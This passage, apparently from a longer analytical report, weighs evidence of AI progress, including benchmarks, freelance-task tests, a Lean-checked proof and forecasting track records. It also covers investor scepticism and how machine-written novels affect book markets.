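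Joining a group costs much less than running a laboratory, so these figures don't rule out hardship at the few places that had depended on the Pentagon. But they do make a general collapse of interest very unlikely. During the 1970s, Simon's promise was failing, some leading laboratories were losing funding and the number of people interested in AI was rising fast, so one curve can't describe all three. Haigh accepts that there was a real winter later. In another column for Communications of the ACM, he dates it from the collapse of a 1980s boom in "expert systems", programs meant to apply the knowledge of human specialists.

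Forecasters correctly predicted what would happen with speech recognition but expected it far too soon. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so "every year, for decades". In 2005 Matthew Paul Thomas collected the dates by which Bill Gates had said speech recognition would be mainstream: 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015.

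Researchers measure speech recognition by the share of words a system gets wrong. In 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of recorded telephone calls, about the same as professional transcribers. But transcribing words is only part of holding a conversation, and according to Pieraccini, meeting the original expectations took nearly thirty years and "a completely different technology".

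A sceptic in 2005 had good reason to distrust the next date that Gates and other forecasters gave for speech recognition, because they had missed earlier ones. But the missed dates were evidence about the forecasters, and anyone who concluded from them that machines would never recognise speech was making a worse mistake than Gates.

### Seven kinds of evidence

There are better ways to find out whether AI has improved than measuring expectations. The list below ranks kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest, but the order is a rule of thumb, since a large, careful benchmark can be stronger evidence than a sloppy trial of paid work.

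1. Results that anyone can check, such as a decoded cipher or a proof that a computer has verified line by line. Nobody has to trust the company. Such a result misleads when the check covers less than the claim. A program can pass every test its customer wrote and fail on a case the customer forgot. A single success also gives no idea of the failure rate.

2. Success on tasks the model can't have seen, because someone wrote them after its training or kept them secret. This rules out memorised answers, but a developer can still try many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose ten versions each have a 40% chance of success on each of 230 tasks, and their luck is independent. The best of the ten will score about 45% on average.

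3. Paid work that meets a client's standards. This is closer to what customers care about than an exam is. Researchers may have to leave out the parts of a job that are hard to test, though, such as finding out what the client really wants, and a success rate doesn't include the cost of spotting the failures.

4. Repetition by people with no stake in the result. It catches luck and honest mistakes. It won't catch a flaw that both teams share, such as leaked questions or a biased judge, and two teams can also disagree merely because they mark differently, as studies of contradictions in AI stories do.

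5. Scores on public benchmarks. These are cheap and easy to compare, but the questions and answers may be in the text on which the model trained. If a model can really solve half the questions on a test, and has memorised the answers to 30% of them, drawn evenly from easy and hard ones, it will score 65%: the 30% it has memorised plus half of the remaining 70%.

6. Demonstrations. Like the holiday-booking video, they may show only the attempt that worked. A person may also have helped off camera, or chosen a task that suits the agent.

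7. Press attention. This measures what editors and readers find interesting. After chatbots took off, the use of AI to predict the shapes of proteins slipped out of the spotlight, as Haigh notes, though it was part of the work that two Nobel prizes honoured in 2024.

 

A tester can look for memorised answers by changing a question slightly. Haigh did this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. He altered a word or two to make each of six versions in which switching no longer helps. ChatGPT recommended switching every time. In one version the host revealed the car, and ChatGPT still advised switching to the remaining door. The model he tested is long out of date, but the method works just as well on new ones.

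### A year of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) combines unseen tasks with paid work. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers, mostly to buy examples of their past work. They kept 240 suitable projects, in fields including architecture, product design, game development, video production and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The median price was $200, though a few cost over $10,000.

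Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work and the finished product that a professional made. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and trained human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as the commissioned work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every item and still be unprofessional.

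To prevent leaks, the researchers published only ten projects and kept the other 230 for scoring. They also made sure nobody could find the briefs by searching the web.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 230. In November 2026 Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, which is 95 projects if the test set was the same size. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. A critic who said in October 2025 that agents could hardly do any freelance project from start to finish was right, but the 2.5% figure no longer describes the leading systems.

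Fable 5.2 still failed on 58.7% of the projects. The score doesn't distinguish a design that needs ten more minutes of work from a useless one, so some of the failed work may still be useful. But a client doesn't know in advance which projects will fail, so has to check them all.

Suppose an AI attempt costs $10, checking it costs $50, and a client who rejects it hires a freelancer for the median price of $200. At a success rate of 2.5%, the client spends an average of $255 per project, and at 21% the average is $218, so hiring the freelancer directly is cheaper in both cases. At 41.3% the average is about $177, a saving of 11%. With these invented costs, the agent saves money only above a success rate of 30%, so capability could improve for a long time before clients benefited from using it.

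The score also doesn't estimate how much freelance work AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to people or doing physical work, and jobs whose results take time to judge, such as raising a website's search ranking. Each project counts equally, whether it cost $50 or $10,000. The comparison favors humans in one respect, because all the human work in it had been completed successfully, while a newly hired freelancer would sometimes fail.

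### A proof that publicity can't inflate

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is stronger evidence of a narrower ability. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. Unlike the laboratory problems of Simon's day, it was not chosen to make a machine look capable.

The proof language Lean checks every step, so nobody has to read the first version's 17.4 million lines, which would take about 200 days of nonstop reading at one line a second. A mathematician still needs to read the final statement and its definitions, to be sure that they express the real hypothesis, and check Lean's list of assumptions to confirm that the proof adds none of its own. Press releases and reviews have no effect on whether a step passes Lean's check.

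Selecting the best attempt doesn't weaken a proof either. If a thousand attempts failed before one succeeded, the theorem is still true, though the failures would matter for judging how reliably AI can prove theorems. The amount of human help matters for that too. A mathematician at Anthropic worked on the proof with Claude, so it shows what a person and an AI system can do together on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. It isn't evidence that Claude can design a kitchen or write a good ending to a novel.

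### Overpaying for something that works

Investors were growing gloomier as these results appeared. On 5 November 2026, four days before Anthropic published the 41.3% score, America's technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their spending on AI, whether that spending would be profitable, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. All of these worries make sense even if the models keep improving.

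Professional investors had similar doubts. *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers. The share who said companies were investing too much in AI exceeded the share who said too little by a record 38 percentage points. In the same survey, 52% expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months.

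Gartner (2026) calculated in October that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover the spending they had announced, the cost of financing it and a 12% return. Even $6 trillion, which would be an extraordinary commercial success, would fall $2.5 trillion short. Gartner warned that if spending continues at its current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of it could be exposed to impairment, meaning that owners may have to record their assets as worth less than they paid.

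A technology can work perfectly and still lose its owners money if competition passes the benefit to customers. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and is expected to earn $3 billion a year after running costs for five years, for a total profit of $5 billion. If rivals build so many data centres that those earnings halve, the owners lose $2.5 billion, even though the computers run as well as before and customers get the same service for less.

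The internet is the familiar example. Investors correctly expected it to change how people shop, but they paid too much for internet shares. The Nasdaq Composite lost almost four-fifths of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't return to its old peak until 2015. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%. Yet the number of people online kept rising throughout the crash, and Amazon's sales nearly doubled between 1999 and 2001.

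Stringham, who advises companies on using AI, compares asking whether AI is overvalued today with asking whether the internet was overvalued in 1996. The comparison depends heavily on the year chosen. Someone who bought the Nasdaq index at the end of 1996 could have sold it for nearly four times as much in March 2000, while someone who bought at that peak waited fifteen years to break even. An investor can't tell from the quality of the technology which of those dates 2026 resembles. Stringham also writes that every major technology looks overhyped at its peak and undervalued in its trough, but this is true by definition, since people identify the peak and the trough only by looking back at the prices.

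Falling share prices could still slow AI down later, because companies buy new computers partly with investors' money. Haigh says the slump after the expert-systems boom lasted two decades. Someone who expects a repeat should predict a specific failure of the models, such as no agent scoring above 60% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027. A further fall in the Nasdaq wouldn't make that prediction true.

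## Scoring what enthusiasts and sceptics predicted

A single prediction, such as one about the Remote Labor Index, can fail through bad luck. To find out whether enthusiasts expect too much of AI or sceptics too little, we need many predictions, a fair way to choose them and a way to score them.

### Two measures

Call the probability that a forecaster gave an event p, and call the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a set of forecasts:

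Brier score = the average of (p − o)²

Forecast bias = the average of p − the average of o

The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The bias shows the direction of the error, and is positive if the forecaster expected too much.

Suppose an enthusiast makes ten claims about what AI will do, each at 80%, and four come true. The bias is 0.8 − 0.4, or +0.4. For the Brier score, each success counts as 0.04 and each failure as 0.64, so the average is 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If 80% had been the right probability and the claims were independent, four or fewer would come true only about 0.6% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

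Suppose a sceptic gives ten such claims 20% each, and six come true. The Brier score is again 0.40, but the bias is −0.4. A result that bad would be just as unlikely to happen by luck. The comparison works only if every claim is worded as something AI will do, so a sceptic who is 80% sure that AI will fail an exam is scored as giving it a 20% chance of passing.

Smaller biases are much harder to detect. Distinguishing a bias of 0.1 from luck takes about sixty independent claims, each made with 80% confidence, and claims about AI are seldom independent. If six of the enthusiast's ten claims depended on the same breakthrough, so that all six came true or failed together, an unbiased forecaster would have a 20% chance of at least six failures, rather than 0.6%. The enthusiast's record would still be unimpressive, but it wouldn't prove bias.

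### Choosing the predictions

The choice of which predictions to score can decide the verdict. Suppose enthusiasts and sceptics each make fifty claims with 80% confidence and each get forty right, as well-calibrated forecasters would. Each side still has ten failures, so a writer who reports only one side's failures can make that side look as if it is always wrong.

Writers can also quote selectively from real records. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by investors, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Either the hits or the misses alone would fill an article. Even the full record doesn't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because a 48% hit rate would show overconfidence if they had been 80% sure of each forecast, but not if they had been 30% sure.

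This section uses dated lists of predictions that enthusiasts and sceptics published before the outcomes were known, and it counts vague and unresolved predictions instead of dropping them. The heads of AI laboratories rarely publish such lists. They make claims one at a time, and people remember those claims partly because they were bold, so the claims can show what a particular person got wrong but not how often laboratory heads are wrong.

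### Predictions that are hard to lose

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept one of the longest public records of any sceptic. He published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In March 2023, he added nine more about systems like ChatGPT in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, covering the years to 2030.

None of the nine predictions has a probability, and none has reached its deadline. Some could hardly fail, such as the prediction that people would build surprising things nobody had yet conceived of. One has clearly come true already, since it has become easier to build software that resembles existing software. Another is half right. Brooks expected that any reliable application would have to be "super-boxed in", which would severely limit its creativity. Yet Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis with proofs that had to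 pass Lean's check, which is about as boxed in as a model can be. The riskiest prediction is that no viable robot will make meaningful use of such models by 2030, though "viable" and "meaningful" leave room for argument.

So Brooks's nine predictions produce no Brier score. Any account of his record should include this, because otherwise a forecaster could protect a good score by being vague about everything difficult. Brooks did consider that he might be wrong, and asked whether he was "just pattern matching" after watching so many earlier waves of excitement end badly.

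His 2018 list is more precise, but most of its predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it would still come true if the technology stalled for a century. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, meaning that many things are taking even longer than he expected, but "no earlier than" predictions can't be scored as wrong for that.

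Brooks took a bigger risk by predicting that AI's generally accepted "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that researchers had already published. Language models fit that prediction exactly, and the key paper dates from 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the year. His less formal remarks were less accurate. In January 2023, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023), he wrote that language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning that there "may be yet another AI winter" soon. No winter had come by December 2026, though he had said only that one might.

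Gary Marcus, whose bet with Miles Brundage is still open, did something more useful at the start of 2025 when he listed 25 predictions for the year in *Review of past predictions* and sorted them by high, medium and low confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" meant 90%, he should have expected about fifteen, so he wasn't overconfident. But he judged the results himself, and many of the seventeen were good predictions that things would go on as before, which few enthusiasts would have bet against. For example, he predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, power consumption would rise and models would still make things up.

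### Capability

Besides answering the bestseller question, AI researchers in the 2016 survey predicted when AI would reach 31 other milestones. In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened. By his count, the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late, so their errors did not lean in either direction.

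The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones had arrived before their median predicted dates and none after. For eight of the nine, the researchers had thought there was less than a 10% chance of success so soon.

Nine milestones came early and none came late, but none could have been late by June 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. Scoring forecasts before they are due exaggerates how often forecasters underestimated progress, because an event can come early at any time but can't be late until its date has passed.

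Better evidence against the 2022 panel is that it misjudged what AI could do at the time. It predicted that in 2027 AI would become good enough at poker to win the World Series, but the judges Alexander consulted agreed that a program had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the panel had placed four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds suitably cautious, regardless of when they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for a typical milestone moved three years later.

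By the end of 2026, 28 of the 32 dates from the first survey will have passed, but only six from the second. The biggest surprise since Alexander wrote is that AI proved theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2026. The 2016 researchers expected this in 2066, and the 2022 researchers in 2037. But the 2016 researchers were too optimistic about robots, expecting one to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. None had by mid-2023, and Brooks reported in January 2026 that progress on dexterous robot hands had been "very slow".

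Forecasters in tournaments also underestimated AI's progress on tests that a computer can mark. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with outstanding records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions with known outcomes. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%.

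On the benchmark questions, a good forecaster would have given, on average, about a 50% chance of models scoring at least as high as they eventually did, because results would exceed sound expectations about as often as they fell short. Both groups' averages were well below that. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because they also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

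People who already expected rapid progress made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, half of whom thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). It was too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88% against 80.9%).

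Three of the survey's forecasts can also be given a Brier score. The forecasters gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% to three increases in OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, and all three happened. The score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, and the bias is −0.48. But OpenAI made all three ratings itself, largely because of the same models, so this is closer to one result than three. A fourth question was void because OpenAI dropped the category.

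The boldest enthusiasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, finds that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. The group also found an error in one of its published graphs. Progress in the length of coding tasks went at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the group's model should have produced. The first figure counts under the rule about publishing in advance, but the second is still useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the corrected model.

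In 2026 AI progressed faster than some of these forecasters expected too. Ajeya Cotra had come third in the 2025 survey, with forecasts for its benchmarks that were somewhat too high. In January she listed ten tasks for the year, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them in August with help from two AI models. AI had learned to play a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and had solved every problem at the 2026 Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel, a kind of story game. Cotra thought it had met the prediction about a paper for a top mathematics journal in spirit, though perhaps not in the writing. It was still far from able to organise a wedding for a hundred guests.

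The ten predictions had an average probability of 50%, and four came true if the doubtful cases count as successes, a bias of +0.1. If the two remaining tasks given an 80% chance, a short video and a child's birthday party, also come true by New Year, the bias becomes −0.1. Either bias could be due to chance. Cotra nevertheless judges that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, which a count of correct predictions is too coarse to show.

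Expert opinion changed more slowly than the systems did. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. The forecast came true, which gives it a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But it came true within a year, and 60% spread evenly over fifteen years implies only about a 4% chance in any one year.

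A smaller disagreement, over when AI would match the best human forecasters, may have been resolved almost as fast. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, thought it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. By July 2026, AI had probably matched top human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Silver's range looks much too long, but Cowen hasn't quite been proved right, because professionals still beat AI in a spring tournament described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

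### Reliability

Sceptics have their best record here. Marcus predicted with high confidence that AI agents would be "endlessly hyped" in 2025 but far from reliable outside narrow uses. The Remote Labor Index supports his prediction: that October, the best agent successfully completed only 2.5% of its freelance projects. Elon Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would probably be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025. His phrase is vague, but no reasonable reading of it fits that result.

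Self-driving taxis show that the verdict on a prediction can depend heavily on whether the system has to work without human help. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo, Google's sister company, was offering something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. Brooks classes this as "hemming and hawing", because people at a control centre help the cars when they get stuck. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars requested human confirmation at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions.

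Brooks was too pessimistic by about seven years from a passenger's point of view, but he may yet be right if the test is whether the service saves the cost of human staff. His distinction is fair, but he drew it after the service had appeared, when a forecaster has a strong motive to find one. He has since been stricter with himself. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he accepts that services like Waymo's would count against another prediction, that such taxis wouldn't reach fifty big American cities before 2028. He still scores that prediction in his favour, since Waymo was aiming for only ten by the end of 2026.

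The sceptics' advantage on reliability may be shrinking. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected METR's time horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. However, a system with an 80% success rate still fails one time in five, so it needs supervision.

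### Adoption

The best-known dated claim by a laboratory head is about adoption. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

If he meant the whole industry's code, his prediction was far too high. In the first quarter of 2026, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI had written about 30% of the code they merged into their products, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at 30*. The disclosed share is much lower in open-source software. In *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt (2026) searched the records of 5,682 widely used projects and found that the share of changes openly crediting an AI tool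 rose from 0.48% to 5.32% over the eleven months to July 2026. These figures are minimums, because programmers don't have to mention the tool.

On a kinder reading, Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. He later said the 90% figure was "absolutely true now" at Anthropic and some of the companies it works with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim about seven months after the prediction and doubted it was true even then. So the first deadline was probably too early on either reading.

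When the second deadline arrived, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be generating 90% or more of all new lines of code, although the blog had saved the quotation expecting to mock it. This doesn't necessarily contradict DX, because much generated code never reaches a product. Suppose that people write 70 of every 100 merged lines, AI writes the other 30, and people discard nothing they write. For AI to account for 90% of all lines written, it would have to generate 630, of which 600 would be discarded. That is a lot of waste, but not an absurd amount for a tool that can rewrite a file in seconds.

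Amodei's predicted share of AI-written code was too high for the date he gave, but he was much less wrong about the direction. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the share of code developers attribute to AI had nearly doubled by the second quarter of 2026. Someone who had dismissed his claim and planned for AI to write a tenth of all code would have been further off than he was.

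### Economic effect

Almost everyone underestimated revenue. The forecasters in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's figure times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The right figure was about $6.4 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even this would have led to a forecast of at most $19.2 billion, because forecasters usually assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Cotra made much the same mistake, according to Planned Obsolescence. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, though it overestimated most other things.

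Revenue shows what customers pay, which can be much more than what they gain. A study in *Science* found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that only experienced programmers benefited, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* found that the number of changes developers completed rose by only 10 to 15% from November 2024 to February 2026. The typical change has since become much larger, so counting changes may miss some of the gain, though more code doesn't always mean better software. *AI 2027*'s graders concede that they overestimated the speed-up to AI research, partly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping when they began.

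The same split appears in the argument over jobs. In early 2023 Gary Smith and Jeffrey Funk attacked a manifesto in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had forecast that AI would make huge numbers of white-collar and blue-collar jobs obsolete. Mind Matters' *Dear Silicon Valley* summarises their case that ChatGPT bungled answers, stated falsehoods with authority and was less reliable than Altman claimed. They were right about ChatGPT in 2023, but its faults that year are weak evidence about a forecast with no date, and neither side has yet been proved right on jobs. Marcus's prediction was easier to score. He correctly predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025.

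Critics have called chatbots a bubble since 2023, and that claim needs a date just as claims about capability do. Marcus predicted, with medium confidence, that 2025 "could well be" the year when the big AI companies' valuations started to fall. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. He had already admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024. He then predicted that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of the bubble, though he allowed that valuations might rise further first. The Nasdaq's record in October 2026 doesn't support that prediction, but it doesn't refute it either, because he had allowed for a further rise.

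### The claims side by side

The table leaves out claims too vague to score. A median forecast is one the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low.

| Claim | Made | Probability | Outcome by December 2026 | Too high or too low? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | | |
| AI proves theorems worthy of a top journal by 2066 (researchers) | 2016 | 50% | Happened in 2026 | Too low |
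| The same by 2037 (researchers) | 2022 | 50% | Happened in 2026 | Too low |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (superforecasters) | 2022 | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
| 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 (survey) | Around January 2025 | Median | 40.7% | About right |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | None | 74.5% | Too high |
| AI helps solve a Millennium Problem by 2040 (experts) | 2025 | 60% | Happened in November 2026 | Too low on timing |
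| **Reliability** | | | | |
| AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 (Musk) | April 2024 | "Probably" | Did not happen | Too high |
| Agents unreliable throughout 2025 (Marcus) | January 2025 | "High confidence" | True | About right |
| No fully flexible driverless taxis before 2032 (Brooks) | January 2018 | None | In service, with remote human help | Too low, unless the help disqualifies them |
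| 3.4-hour tasks at 80% success by end of 2026 (experts) | Spring 2026 | Median | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Almost certainly too low |
| **Adoption** | | | | |
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 (Amodei) | March 2025 | "I think" | About 30% of merged code in early 2026 | Too high |
| **Economic effect** | | | | |
| $16 billion in revenue by end of 2025 (survey) | Around January 2025 | Median | $30.4 billion | Too low |
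| AI companies' valuations start to fall in 2025 (Marcus) | January 2025 | "Medium confidence" | OpenAI's rose by two-thirds | Too low |

More rows are marked "too low" than "too high", but a simple count would be misleading. The four capability rows marked "too low" are all about mathematics and reflect the same run of progress, so they amount to fewer than four separate mistakes. The "too high" rows also come mostly from individuals making bold public statements, while the "too low" rows come mostly from groups, whose medians are little affected by their boldest members.

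The forecasts people argue about most are also missing, because they aren't due yet. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100, so we can't use the scores so far to decide whom to believe about the longer run.

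## What machine-written novels do to authors, publishers and readers

A machine-written novel can affect other writers without being very good, as long as it is cheap enough to publish on the chance that somebody buys it. An author who spends 500 hours on a book and values that time at $15 an hour needs $7,500 to break even, or 3,750 sales at $2 a copy. When software can draft a book for under $3, two sales cover the cost of drafting, so a novel that will sell only fifty copies is worth publishing.

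If many people publish machine-written novels, the number of titles will probably rise, and the average title will probably earn less unless readers' spending rises as fast. Readers can't sample everything, so they will probably rely more on authors they know and on shops' recommendations. Disputes over who wrote a book will probably become more common too. So far, there is good evidence on the number of titles but much weaker evidence on how the extra titles have affected authors' earnings.

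### How many more books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that monthly book releases tripled from 2022 to late 2025. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* suggests a slightly smaller rise, from about 120,000 new Amazon e-books a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 three years later. Releases were already growing before ChatGPT, from between 80,000 and 100,000 a month in early 2021. If that growth had continued in a straight line, releases would have reached roughly 180,000 a month by late 2025, so most of the increase is beyond the earlier trend.

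Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. The average book now gets fewer ratings and fewer stars, and ranks lower in sales, mainly because of these books. But most of the gap in readership between books with and without AI text exists because authors who use AI tend to attract fewer readers anyway.

### Fourteen thousand genre books

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) is the most detailed study of how machine-written books affect other books. It examined 14,419 self-published works of genre fiction, such as romances, thrillers and fantasy, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The books were chosen at random within each genre from titles that had ranked at least once among Amazon's 1.5 million best sellers, and their sales were followed to the end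 of June 2026. One of the five largest publishers supplied the daily sales figures, which outsiders can't inspect.

The researchers ran the full text of every book, chapter by chapter, through a detector called Pangram, which divides the text into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the share of its passages that Pangram does not label as human-written. A book that scores above 25% counts as having "substantial" AI text, and one that scores above zero and up to 25% counts as having "light" AI text.

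Pangram's published tests found a false-positive rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied to each passage independently, a human-written novel of 200 passages would have about an 8% chance of at least one false positive, so some of the "light" books may contain no AI text at all. A score above 25% would require more than fifty false positives, which is very unlikely unless the detector consistently misclassified an author's style. Even then, a machine may not have written the whole book, since up to three-quarters of the passages may be human-written. The detector also wouldn't flag a novel that a chatbot plotted and a person wrote.

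The table covers pre-orders and each book's first 90 days on sale.

| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of passages | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% of passages | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A book with substantial AI text therefore earned about half as much, on average, as a book with none. The 25% threshold is arbitrary, but the pattern also holds at 10%, where AI-heavy books made up 24.9% of titles and earned 15.2% of revenue, and at 50%, where they made up 15.0% of titles and earned 7.1% of revenue.

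These averages cover a period in which the AI-heavy books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 in its first year from 80,431 sales, or about $8 a copy, and eight titles under a single author name brought in $1.7 million. Both figures are before Amazon's cut.

Most authors who tried AI did not start publishing faster. Of 824 author names that released a book with substantial AI text, 311 published more per month afterwards than before. Among the 385 that released further such books, 287 did, but this figure overstates AI's effect because some of those names were new, so any later book counted as an increase from zero.

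### How much of the flood is real

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the new books cause market dilution, a fall in what each work earns because many substitutes have entered the market. They report that the total number of books released grew 38.3-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. By the end of that period, 19.2 times as many books were selling as at the start, but they brought in only 8.9 times as much revenue.

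But the study's catalogue contains no book released before January 2023, so it holds one quarter's books at the end of the first quarter and thirteen quarters' books at the end of the period. It would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter. Dividing the catalogue's 38.3-fold growth by 13 gives about 2.9, so the average quarter had about 2.9 times as many releases as the first, which is still rapid growth but far less than 38-fold.

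Starting from an empty shelf also distorts revenue per book. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every quarter after that. In the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 books earn $220,000, an average of $169. Revenue per selling book has fallen by 83% since the first quarter, although no author is worse off. In the study it fell by 54%, so the quarterly figures alone can't show that anyone is losing money.

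The researchers also made a better comparison, using what books published in 2023 and 2025 earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. This keeps differences in time on sale from skewing the result. Revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no AI text. The second result is more important because thousands of poorly selling AI books would lower the overall average even if human authors earned as much as before, but they can't lower the average for books with no AI text unless they affect those books' sales.

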